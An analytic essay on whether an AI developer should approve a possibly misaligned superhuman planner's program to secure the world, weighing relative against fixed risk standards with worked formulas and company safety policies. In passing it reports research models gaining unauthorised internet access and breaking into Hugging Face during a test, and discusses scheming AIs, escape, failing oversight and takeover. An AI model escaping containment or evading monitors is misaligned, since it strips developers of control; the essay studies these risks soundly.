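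Whether this acceleration raises r depends on who is speeding up. If only the leader is, its lead grows and the first factor falls. But rivals can use AI in their research too. If their pace also doubles, a rival that would have needed six months to reach the leader's current level now needs three. A rival can also be dangerous without overtaking the leader if it builds a system capable enough to cause a catastrophe. On balance, the acceleration seems to be a reason to raise r, and probably a stronger reason than the compute gap is to lower it.

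OpenAI, a leading developer, recently paused training of its most capable models. In September 2026, one of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause began on September 20, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed 11 days later, on October 1. During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed requiring developers to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning (training by reward) run. The company had already announced a two-week training pause in August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

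If OpenAI is one of the rivals, its willingness to stop is a reason to lower the second factor a little, because a developer that pauses to fix a problem is less likely to deploy a misaligned system, but the incident that caused the pause is a reason to raise it. The pause is little help in estimating the harm from refusing a program to secure the world, because it lasted eleven days, which is short even compared with a three-month lead, and refusing the program could leave the world without protection for years. Axios wrote in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some of their work but "neither is stopping". In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Such a pause could lower r for everyone, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that agreement might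 be difficult.

### Misuse and the leader's own systems

Refusing can also end badly even if no AI is misaligned, because people can misuse systems that do what they are told. In its policy paper, OpenAI warns that AI can help attackers steal credentials and exploit security flaws, and describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders may have the advantage. If the planner's program would strengthen defenses during that period, that is another reason not to refuse it.

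Suppose misuse carries a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, independent of the danger from rivals. If the program would prevent misuse, the risk of refusing rises to 1 - (0.70 × 0.95) = 0.335, and the break-even probability falls from 71 to 66 percent. If the program would do nothing about misuse, the 5 percent applies whatever the leadership decides, so every chance of survival shrinks by the same proportion and the break-even probability stays at 71 percent. Other dangers therefore strengthen the case for a plan only if the plan would reduce them.

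A small group might also use obedient AI to seize power permanently. This falls outside the definition of catastrophe used so far, because some humans would still be in control, but most people would want to count it. Approving the plan can create the same danger, since whoever commands an aligned planner that can stop every rival could abuse that power. The leadership would then have to include the chance of abuse in both e and r.

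Refusal also leaves the planner running on the leader's computers. If it is misaligned, it might escape or do serious harm without anyone approving its program, just as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. If this adds a 10 percent chance of catastrophe when the planner is misaligned, the total risk of refusing in that case is 1 - (0.70 × 0.90) = 0.37, and the break-even probability falls from 71 to 68 percent. But the leadership can deal with this danger more directly by locking the planner down or switching it off, so the danger is a poor reason to carry out the planner's program.

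## The argument for a relative standard

The break-even formula gives the level of confidence at which approving a plan and refusing it are equally dangerous. It doesn't show that the leadership should decide by comparing them. Someone could accept every number in the running case and still think that nobody may take a 22 percent chance of ending the world, whatever the alternative. The relative standard allows people to approve a plan when that is less risky than the best available alternative, and the case for it goes roughly like this:

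1. Every option open to the leadership carries some risk of catastrophe.
2. Refusing the plan leaves a risk, r, that the leadership can estimate at least roughly.
3. If the planner is aligned, its plan would remove much of that risk.
4. The leadership ought to choose the option with the least expected harm.
5. So approving the plan can be right even if the leadership is far from certain that the planner is aligned.

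The first three premises are empirical, and evidence about the rivals or the plan could disprove any of them. The fourth is a moral premise that such evidence could not settle. It combines the ideas that expected harm should decide the matter and that a catastrophe counts the same whoever causes it.

The conclusion is fairly modest, because the leadership can approve a plan while far from certain only if refusing is quite dangerous.

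### A last resort

Karnofsky, who described the imaginary company Magma, accepts the comparison in theory. He writes in a footnote that a developer should deploy an AI system if not deploying it is riskier, but adds that the risks are hard to assess and that developers will easily convince themselves that their own systems are the safer ones.

He is more cautious when he imagines the choice in detail. If Magma believed others were about to deploy dangerous systems, it could ask governments to suppress AI development, and he is willing to consider cyberattacks and threats of military force. He can also imagine Magma arguing for deploying its own system despite a real risk that the system is misaligned, but he thinks this should be "a true last resort".

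The relative standard already includes part of that caution, since a plan has to beat every alternative, including an appeal to governments. But Karnofsky also wants a high bar because of the developer's bias, which amounts to requiring the plan to win by a margin. If the leadership required approval to be at most half as risky as refusal, the confidence it needs at r = 0.30 would rise from 71 to 88 percent.

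He doesn't think the alternative is safe either. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, he put the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 even if humanity stays reckless, but insisted that people are taking far more risk than they should. If all the bad outcomes were catastrophes, and refusing the plan left the world on that path, r would be about 0.5 and the break-even probability would be 47 percent.

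Ryan Greenblatt comes closer to recommending the gamble. His post *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, written for the AI safety research group Redwood Research, discusses letting AIs do nearly all the work of developing safer successors, handling outside threats and making strategic decisions. This is a bigger step than approving one plan, though the program in the running case would also entrust a great deal to the planner. Greenblatt thinks full deference is probably the best strategy available if developers are in a rush and can't buy more time, but he doesn't argue for this view in the post. He also calls the risks huge and says buying time would be highly preferable.

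Greenblatt argues that the decision depends heavily on the alternatives. Deferring might make sense even if it will probably go badly, because the next developer could be worse. If little enough time is left, it might make sense even if the AIs are probably scheming (secretly working against their developers). In the running case, a planner with only a 40 percent chance of being aligned carries a 56 percent risk of catastrophe, so deferring would make sense only if r were higher than that.

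Greenblatt also guesses that if the first AIs people defer to are good enough, they have perhaps a better than 90 percent chance of managing the remaining dangers with about a month of lead time. That would put e below 0.10, which is consistent with the 0.05 in the running case. But he assumes the AIs have good judgment as well as good intentions, and an aligned planner might lack good judgment.

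He would also rather defer to AIs that are not much more capable than top human experts, because he expects more capable ones to be more likely to scheme. A weaker planner therefore gives the leadership another option to compare. Suppose the leadership is 80 percent confident that its superhuman planner is aligned and 90 percent confident that a weaker one is, and the weaker planner's less effective plan has an e of 0.10. The weaker planner's plan then carries an 18 percent risk of catastrophe, and the stronger planner's carries 22 percent. Both risks are lower than the 30 percent risk of refusing, but only the weaker planner's plan meets the relative standard.

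### Anthropic's move toward the comparison

A developer may have to act before anyone can establish that its system is aligned. *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay on Anthropic's alignment blog, treats this as the likely situation. Its author thinks researchers probably won't understand alignment well enough in time, and are even less likely to know it if they do. The author also thinks competition may prevent developers from waiting. The essay proposes setting up perhaps half a dozen largely independent ways to catch a misaligned system, like the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter, and retraining the system whenever one of them catches something.

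The essay takes no position on how much confidence a developer should have before using a system, so it does not endorse the relative standard. But it shares part of the same reasoning, because the author writes that a developer should investigate possible warning signs more deeply if it has some assurance that others aren't already taking much greater risks. The approach is meant for systems at about the level of human experts, and the author expects its main assumptions to start failing for systems that reason much better than people do, which would include the planner in the running case.

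Anthropic had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what other developers did. Since February 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separated what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, identifies the main justification as a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on all the leading developers and one that slowed down alone might hand the lead to less responsible ones.

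The policy allows what Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis, an argument that its systems add relatively little to the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the decision needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body with a say in who sits on the board), as well as from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. The company must also publish what it knows about its competitors' safety measures and what it has done to encourage regulation.

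Anthropic's commitments are stricter when its competitive position is better. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This fits the formula fairly well, since a long lead keeps r low and a low r requires high confidence. But the commitment ends when the lead does, and the pressure to go ahead will be greatest then.

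Karnofsky led the work on the new policy and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks it is bad for responsible developers to slow down alone when others won't, and is sure that some companies near the frontier would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. But he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like a real alternative, and he can imagine a future in which stopping alone to raise the alarm is the best choice.

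METR suggested an earlier version of this idea when it proposed such policies in 2023, in collaboration with Karnofsky. A developer could continue if the danger from others was unacceptably high and everything else had failed, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe, and be accountable for going ahead. Karnofsky would now tone down the language about immediate danger, because he has found a wide range of cases in which nobody can show convincingly that the risk is low or that it is high.

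Several readers who commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that Anthropic had broken a promise. One said that people had relied on the old commitment when choosing careers. Another said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described it to him as binding, and that if the policy depended on what competitors did, Anthropic should have said so from the start. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected large changes and had seen few specifics about who promised what. Whoever is right, a promise can give a developer a reason to refuse regardless of which option is safest. Under the premise about least expected harm, a promise matters only insofar as breaking it makes later ones less credible.

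Another complaint in the same discussion concerns r. One commenter argued that political support for a pause depends partly on what leading developers tell the public, so developers shouldn't treat its absence as beyond their control. If that is right, a leadership that spent years saying nobody could stop the race has helped make refusing dangerous. It may also have overlooked the option of starting to say that the race can be stopped.

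### Accepting the comparison, rejecting the plans

Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic than any of these people, but he doesn't demand near-certainty in his 2022 list on MIRI's website. He would accept a powerful AI that carries out a task big enough to stop others from destroying the world, if it had a "less than fifty percent" chance of killing more than a billion people. He says he isn't asking for proof or for an AI with perfect human values, and that trolley problems (philosophers' puzzles about killing some people to save others) are not an interesting part of the question.

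If we treat this loosely as a 50 percent limit on the risk of approval, the values of m and e in the running case imply a required confidence of about 47 percent. But Yudkowsky thinks that refusing is very dangerous too. He wrote that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to, and that an AI weak enough to be safe would not stop them. If r were 0.95 and m were 1, the break-even probability would be about 5 percent, so his limit would be stricter than a comparison of the risks of approving and refusing requires.

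He rejects the plans anyway because he believes that no known method comes near the limit. He thinks almost all the difficulty lies in getting from certain death to any real chance of survivors, and that a developer that managed this could probably get the risk below 5 percent with slightly more effort. If he is right, planners with a 40 or 70 percent chance of being aligned would be rare, and the exact break-even point would hardly ever matter.

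He and MIRI now hold that nobody should build such systems. MIRI (2026) wrote in May that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a June update, says the institute changed strategy in 2024 and has since worked to convince policymakers and the public of the need for a global halt to frontier AI development. Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, about the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, reports that they want even Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, to shut down.

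This can be consistent with the relative standard. If careful work raises the chance of alignment only from 1 to 3 percent, and a misaligned planner is certain to kill everyone, then approving the careful developer's plan still carries a 97 percent risk of killing everyone. A global halt would also change the alternative to approving the plan. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that if the big developers held back, they would only delay the disaster unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. An enforced global halt is meant to stop both. If it lowered r to 0.05, no level of confidence in a planner would justify the program in the running case.

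Yudkowsky and Greenblatt could agree on how to decide whether to act on a plan and still disagree about nearly every plan. They mainly disagree about how likely a planner is to be aligned and whether anyone can gain more time.

### Causing a catastrophe and failing to prevent one

Most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them. The premise about least expected harm leaves out this difference, which philosophers call the distinction between doing and allowing harm. If the leadership approves the program and the planner wipes out humanity, the leadership will have helped to cause it, whereas if it refuses and a rival's system does the same, the rival made the decision to deploy. One can reasonably say that a developer answers for its own acts first, and that it may not be reckless just because a rival is.

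We can give this distinction a weight in the formula. Let k be how many times worse it is to cause a catastrophe than to fail to prevent one. In the running case the program would stop the rivals, so any catastrophe after approval counts as one the leadership caused. Approval is then acceptable when

k[(1 - p)m + pe] < r

Dividing both sides by k and solving for p as before gives

p* = (m - r/k)/(m - e)

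A weight of 2 therefore has the same effect as halving r, or as requiring approval to be at most half as risky as refusal. With m at 0.90 and e at 0.05, the thresholds are:

| Weight on causing a catastrophe (k) | p* at r = 0.10 | p* at r = 0.30 | p* at r = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| 1.5 | 98% | 82% | 59% |
| 2 | 100% | 88% | 71% |
| 3 | none | 94% | 82% |
| 6 | none | 100% | 94% |
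| 10 | none | none | 99% |

Even a small weight on the distinction between causing a catastrophe and failing to prevent one can change the decision. At r = 0.30, a leadership that is 80 percent confident in its planner should approve the plan if it gives the distinction no weight, but should refuse if it thinks causing a catastrophe is one and a half times as bad.

Very large weights are hard to defend. Suppose the leadership knew that its planner was aligned, so that approval carried a 5 percent risk and refusal 30 percent. With a weight of 10, it would still have to refuse, accepting six times the risk of human extinction to avoid being the cause of it. Most people would probably find that self-indulgent. Refusing isn't entirely passive either, because a developer that keeps building AI systems for other purposes also imposes some risk.

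The best reply to the objection is that a catastrophe would threaten the same people whether the leadership approves the plan or refuses it. In the usual examples, such as killing a healthy patient to give his organs to five others, the victim was in no danger until somebody decided to use him. If approving the plan lowers the risk from 30 to 22 percent, each person's risk falls, so each would have a selfish reason to agree, and nobody is sacrificed for anyone else. A vaccination program that kills a few people but protects many more seems acceptable for similar reasons, even though the people who run it cause those deaths.

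That reply seems right to me but incomplete, because nobody could decline the planner's program the way people can decline a vaccine. It also depends on the leadership's estimate of p. Someone who thinks the planner has only a 60 percent chance of being aligned would believe the program raises their own risk from 30 to 39 percent, and could fairly ask why the developer's opinion should prevail over theirs.

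Carlsmith joined Anthropic, but in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and argues that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence currently justify building it. The only viable justification he sees is that someone else may build it anyway. Yet he took the job, and he doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone.

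Carlsmith also asks whether working for an organization that does more harm than good could be wrong even when the work itself helps. He has a fairly strong intuition that such work is permissible for some safety researchers, but he does not settle the full argument. His intuition offers only limited support for approving a plan, because a researcher who makes a company's systems safer contributes much less directly to the possible catastrophe than a committee that approves the program.

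The leadership may also bear more responsibility for the danger from rivals than the objection assumes. Carlsmith lists the familiar worry that leading AI companies intensify the race and bring dangerous systems closer. A developer that helped create the danger bears some responsibility for it, much as someone who helped start a fire has a special duty to put it out. This reduces the moral difference between approving and refusing, and so lowers k, but it doesn't give the developer any more right to decide for everyone else.

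A weight somewhat above 1 therefore looks easier to defend than no weight or a huge one. The threshold still depends on the alternatives. With a weight of 2, it falls from 100 percent at r = 0.10 to 71 percent at r = 0.60. Only someone who forbids any risk of causing a catastrophe can ignore r.

### Safer than a rival, or safer than refusing

The same premises don't support the stronger conclusion, which people sometimes draw, that a developer may approve any plan that is safer than what a rival would do. The rival might not do it. In the running case, the rival has an 80 percent chance of deploying its system, which would then have a 37.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so r, the risk of refusing, is 0.30. If the leadership is 65 percent confident in its planner, approval carries a risk of about 35 percent, which is lower than the risk from the rival's system if deployed but higher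 than the risk of refusing.

A marginal risk analysis can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose rivals pose a 30 percent risk, and a developer's own system would pose an independent 3 percent risk. The system is ten times safer than the competition, but deploying it raises the total risk from 30 to about 32 percent if the rivals' risk stays the same. To justify deployment on safety grounds, the developer would have to show that it helps bring the rivals' risk below about 28 percent, perhaps by paying for safety research that they adopt. Anthropic's policy requires an account of the benefits when the company relies on such an analysis, but it doesn't specify how large they must be.

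The comparison must also count the risk to everyone, whatever its source. Greenblatt worries about company leaders who would choose a 90 percent chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30 percent chance of an AI takeover, over a realistic agreement with others that gave them a 20 percent chance of building it and no risk of takeover. Those leaders would be comparing their options, but by their own chances of winning. Under the relative standard, they should take the agreement.

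## Fixed limits on acceptable risk

Under the relative standard, a developer may take bigger risks as its rivals become more dangerous. If r in the running case is 0.60, the leadership may approve a program with almost a 60 percent chance of catastrophe. Many people would say that no company may do that, however reckless its rivals are. They hold an absolute standard, under which a plan's risk must stay below a fixed limit.

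If c is the limit, the leadership may approve the plan when (1 - p)m + pe is no greater than c, which means

p ≥ (m - c)/(m - e)

A fixed limit on acceptable risk leaves out the risk of refusing the program. Suppose the program's risk is 0.90 if the planner is misaligned (m) and 0.05 if it is aligned (e). A limit of 10 percent then requires 94 percent confidence in the planner, whether the rivals are harmless or almost certain to destroy the world. A limit below 5 percent rules out the program at any level of confidence, because even an aligned planner's program carries a 5 percent risk.

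### Risks that people did not agree to

Bostrom compared building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, but a heart patient consents to the risk. Nearly everyone the planner's program could kill will never have heard of it, and so cannot have consented.

Consent can't be a strict requirement for every risk. Robert Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that ordinary activities put other people in slight danger all the time. If drivers needed permission from everyone they might hit, nobody could drive. Sven Ove Hansson offers a more workable rule in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He argues that people have a right not to be exposed to risk unless the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Road traffic roughly qualifies, since most people both impose the risk and benefit from the roads.

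The planner's program might benefit everyone if it really lowered the risk of catastrophe from 30 to 22 percent. But it is harder to call the program fair, because the developer's owners would probably gain far more than a farmer in Bolivia, who would bear the same risk and have no say in the decision.

A fixed limit is also easier for outsiders to check. A regulator needs to estimate only p, m and e. These are hard to estimate, but they concern the developer's own system and plan, which the regulator can demand to inspect. The relative standard requires an estimate of r, which depends on rivals' secret research and what they intend to do with it. Because a fixed limit doesn't depend on r, the developer gains nothing by exaggerating how reckless its rivals are.

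The main objection to a fixed limit is that it restrains only the developers who accept it, which is why Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged in its new policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless rivals continue, had not yet arisen.

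The running case supports this reply. A leadership that was 80 percent confident in its planner's alignment and accepted a 10 percent limit on risk would refuse a program with a 22 percent risk, leaving everyone to face a 30 percent risk instead.

This objection has much less force against a limit that binds every developer. OpenAI called for something like this on November 30, 2026, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Under its proposal, labs would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each of a series of capability thresholds before going further. OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or the evidence a lab would need to pass it. If such a rule worked, it would also lower r, so the absolute and relative standards would disagree much less often.

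### Compton's three in a million

The best-known fixed limit on the risk of destroying the world comes from the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a bomb might start a fusion reaction in nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the sea, and that the reaction might spread. J. Robert Oppenheimer reported this concern to Arthur Compton, who led the project's research in Chicago.

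Compton feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but he wrote in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, that accepting "the slavery of the Nazis" would be better than risking the end of humanity. He thought nobody should ever make the bombs unless Oppenheimer's team reached a firm and reliable conclusion that they could not ignite the air or the sea.

That passage contains no number. The figure of three in a million comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a magazine article in 1959. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been above roughly that figure, and the calculated chance turned out to be slightly lower. She reported this without quoting him directly, 17 years after the event.

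The technical record doesn't support her account. In a 1946 Los Alamos report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy a reaction in the air would produce with the energy it would lose. They found a self-sustaining reaction unlikely but gave no probability, and recommended further work. Hans Bethe, who had checked Teller's idea in 1942, wrote in 1976 that ignition was impossible and not a matter of probabilities. Compton very likely insisted on strong assurance before going ahead, but the only source for the number is one secondhand report.

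Even a genuine calculation of three in a million would have offered little reassurance unless the physicists were extremely unlikely to have made a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg make this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose there was one chance in a thousand that the calculation was badly wrong, and a 1 percent chance of ignition if it was. That would add ten in a million to the risk, for a total of about thirteen in a million. American weapons designers made a mistake of this kind in 1954, when they expected a yield of about 6 megatons from the Castle Bravo test and got 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

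Compton's case is also weaker support for an absolute standard than it appears. If an American bomb could ignite the atmosphere, so could a German one, but Germany might never build one, and in fact didn't. Refusing therefore carried the lower risk of extinction, however likely ignition was, and comparing extinction risks would have led Compton to the same decision as a fixed limit. He had to weigh extinction against a German victory, which he thought terrible but not as bad. The leadership in the running case has a harder choice because refusing might end the world too.

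Compton's supposed limit would almost always rule out acting on the plan. Even if the plan carried no risk when the planner was aligned, the chance of misalignment could be at most about 1 in 300,000.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants AI companies to calculate a comparable number. He and three students proposed it in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) and named it the Compton constant. It is the probability that a race to build AI with general human-level abilities ends in humans losing control of the Earth. Tegmark told the Guardian that companies have to work out the percentage, not just feel good about their systems. His own estimate is above 90 percent.

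The research behind the proposal measured how well weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones. The researchers had models play four games, including a debate in front of a judge and a search for hidden flaws in code. They rated the players on the Elo scale from chess and fitted curves showing how performance in each game changed with general ability. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91 percent. The researchers calculated that oversight of a system 400 points stronger would succeed 52 percent of the time in the debate game and less than 14 percent in the other three, even with intermediate systems helping.

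These results are a reason for pessimism about oversight, but they don't establish a 90 percent chance of losing control. Oversight can fail without harm if the stronger system is aligned, and the games don't measure how likely that is. Developers may also have other methods, and nobody knows whether curves fitted to games will hold for systems that don't exist yet. An estimate this uncertain could still help rule out the claim that the risk is negligible, but no one could use it to show that a system was below a limit of three in a million.

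### Tolerable risk in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators have used numerical limits on risk for decades. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set out its approach in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (first published in 1988) and extended it to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which has since taken over nuclear regulation from the HSE, adds targets for accidents that kill many people.

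| Risk | Highest tolerable chance per year |
|---|---|
| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 |
| Death of a member of the public from an industrial risk | 1 in 10,000 |
| Death of a member of the public from a new nuclear power station | 1 in 100,000 |
| An accident at a nuclear site that kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 |

HSE used the argument from consent to set a limit for the public ten times stricter than the limit for workers. The public has the risk imposed on it for the benefit of society, while workers have some choice and share more directly in the benefits.

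HSE rules out an activity whose risk is above the limit unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. An operator that meets the limit must still keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Regulators usually stop asking for further reductions only when an individual's risk is down to about 1 in a million per year.

The risk from the planner's program far exceeds these limits. A 1 in 10,000 risk every year for 50 years adds up to about 0.5 percent. Approving the program at 80 percent confidence exposes everyone to a 22 percent risk, 44 times as much. Even if the planner were certain to be aligned, the risk would be 5 percent, ten times as much. The program's failure would also be worse than a nuclear accident, which would leave most people alive to deal with the consequences.

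Nuclear engineers can work with such small numbers because they have records of how often pumps and valves fail and can trace which combinations of failures would release radiation, but nobody has failure rates for superhuman planners.

Nuclear power also shows that a fixed limit on one option protects people only if the alternative isn't worse. Our World in Data, a research site based at Oxford, estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03. More people die if strict rules make reactors so expensive that a country burns coal instead.

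### Safety cases

A limit is useful only if someone has to show that a system meets it. In many dangerous industries, the operator shows this with a safety case, which Britain's Ministry of Defence defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Because the operator has to make the case for safety, a regulator can refuse permission without proving the platform is dangerous.

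A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. A committee could easily make the same mistake about an AI planner that had behaved well in every test.

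*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make that an AI system is safe into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would prevent it from causing one, it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. Very little of this is available for the planner in the running case, because it is highly capable and its main safeguard, human review, doesn't work on a plan the reviewers can't follow. The leadership would have to argue that the planner is trustworthy, or rely on other AI systems and show that those are trustworthy too.

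OpenAI wants safety cases for training its most advanced models, but calls them an aspiration and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It has made more practical progress with staged reviews. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, and OpenAI has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it could not yet meet its own safety standards.

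The 日本時事新聞 news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) says that OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it doesn't yet think it can rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Once employees can use a model on the internet and on company systems, OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment.

The same report describes how the safeguards performed in September, when OpenAI paused training because a research model had sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected the incident within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and the company stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

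Staged reviews suit systems that developers can release gradually. The leadership could put its planner through all three stages and learn a lot about it, but the program to secure the world has no equivalent of a limited release to employees. An order to halt would stop the planner's output but would not undo steps people had already taken.

### What the rules allow when competitors are careless

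Most leading developers have published rules about when they will stop or add safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine company policies with capability thresholds, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three have included a clause about competitors.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a fairly narrow clause that lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. The company must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. A forecast that a rival will release something dangerous in six months would not be enough, so the leadership in the running case could not use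 this clause.

The framework also makes a less conspicuous allowance for competitors. When OpenAI's safety advisers decide whether its safeguards are sufficient, they take into account the baseline risk from other companies' systems.

The framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development of any model that reaches the "Critical" level in a category such as cybersecurity until it has specified adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework as its Astra model approached that level. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the rules before any model reached it, so this isn't necessarily evasion. But a company that sets its own limit can also change it when the limit would start to restrict its work.

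Anthropic's firmest promises depend on what its competitors do. One is the commitment to delay while it has a clear lead. Another is to match or exceed competitors' precautions, delaying if it has to, if every competitor with a highly capable model can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither promise applies in a close race against careless rivals, which is when r is likely to be highest. Anthropic has in effect written the relative standard into its policy, though it also commits to admitting when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from everyone else.

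The conditions may soon matter. Anthropic uses "highly capable" to mean a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which the company determined that it had met this threshold because of the models it expects to build. Anthropic does not think its newest released model has crossed the threshold. The promise to delay also requires clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

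Anthropic can do more than it has promised. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. A company can therefore slow down on its own without having committed to a fixed limit, but outsiders can't count on it to do so again.

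Google DeepMind set a broader condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, warning that whether it adopted the whole set of precautions might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it listed no tests that it would have to pass before taking fewer precautions.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is closest to an absolute standard. Companies that sign it agree to develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the assessment. Its measures on accepting risk make no exception for a developer whose rivals are more reckless. But the code gives no figure comparable to HSE's 1 in 10,000. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them to the EU's AI Office, so two companies could both comply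 while accepting very different risks.

### A comparison under a ceiling

The two standards can be combined. Under a hybrid standard, the leadership may approve a plan only if approval is less risky than the best alternative and the risk is also below a fixed ceiling. The confidence it needs is whichever of the two thresholds is higher. With m at 0.90 and e at 0.05, that gives:

| Ceiling on the risk of approval | r = 0.10 | r = 0.30 | r = 0.60 |
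|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| 50% | 94% | 71% | 47% |
| 25% | 94% | 76% | 76% |
| 10% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | none | none | none |

British nuclear regulation similarly sets a maximum risk and weighs costs against benefits below that limit. The table shows that this approach is hard to apply to the planner. Any limit that a nuclear regulator would recognize would prohibit the program outright, and allowing it would require a limit far higher than that of any other industry.

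The hybrid is coherent only if the ceiling applies solely to risks the leadership would itself impose. If it ruled out every option with more than a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the leadership in the running case could neither approve at 22 percent nor refuse at 30, and the rule would give no guidance. The narrower ceiling depends on the moral difference between causing a catastrophe and failing to prevent one, and it can require the leadership to choose a much riskier option. Suppose r is 0.60 and the leadership is 90 percent confident in its planner. Approval carries a risk of 13.5 percent, so a 10 percent ceiling would force the leadership to refuse and leave everyone with a 60 percent risk, more than four times as high.

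A ceiling on the risk of each decision is easy to get around. A developer could divide a program into ten parts, each with an independent 9 percent risk, and stay under a 10 percent ceiling every time. The combined risk would be about 61 percent (1 - 0.91^10). The ceiling would have to cover everything the developer does over a period, as the annual limits for nuclear sites do.

A ceiling on risk would be better used to settle who may decide. A developer could act on its own comparison when the risk is below the ceiling, but above it would need permission from a public authority that answers to at least some of the people at risk. HSE's exception for exceptional reasons works a little like this, because the operator doesn't decide what counts as exceptional. Anthropic requires its board and trust to approve any decision that depends heavily on a comparison with competitors, which is a weaker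 version because neither body represents the public.

This leaves the consent problem partly unsolved. One government can't consent for the whole world, and it might want the planner's power for itself. It might also take longer to decide than the leader's lead time allows. But the government would be less inclined than the developer to trust the developer's planner, and it has options the developer lacks.

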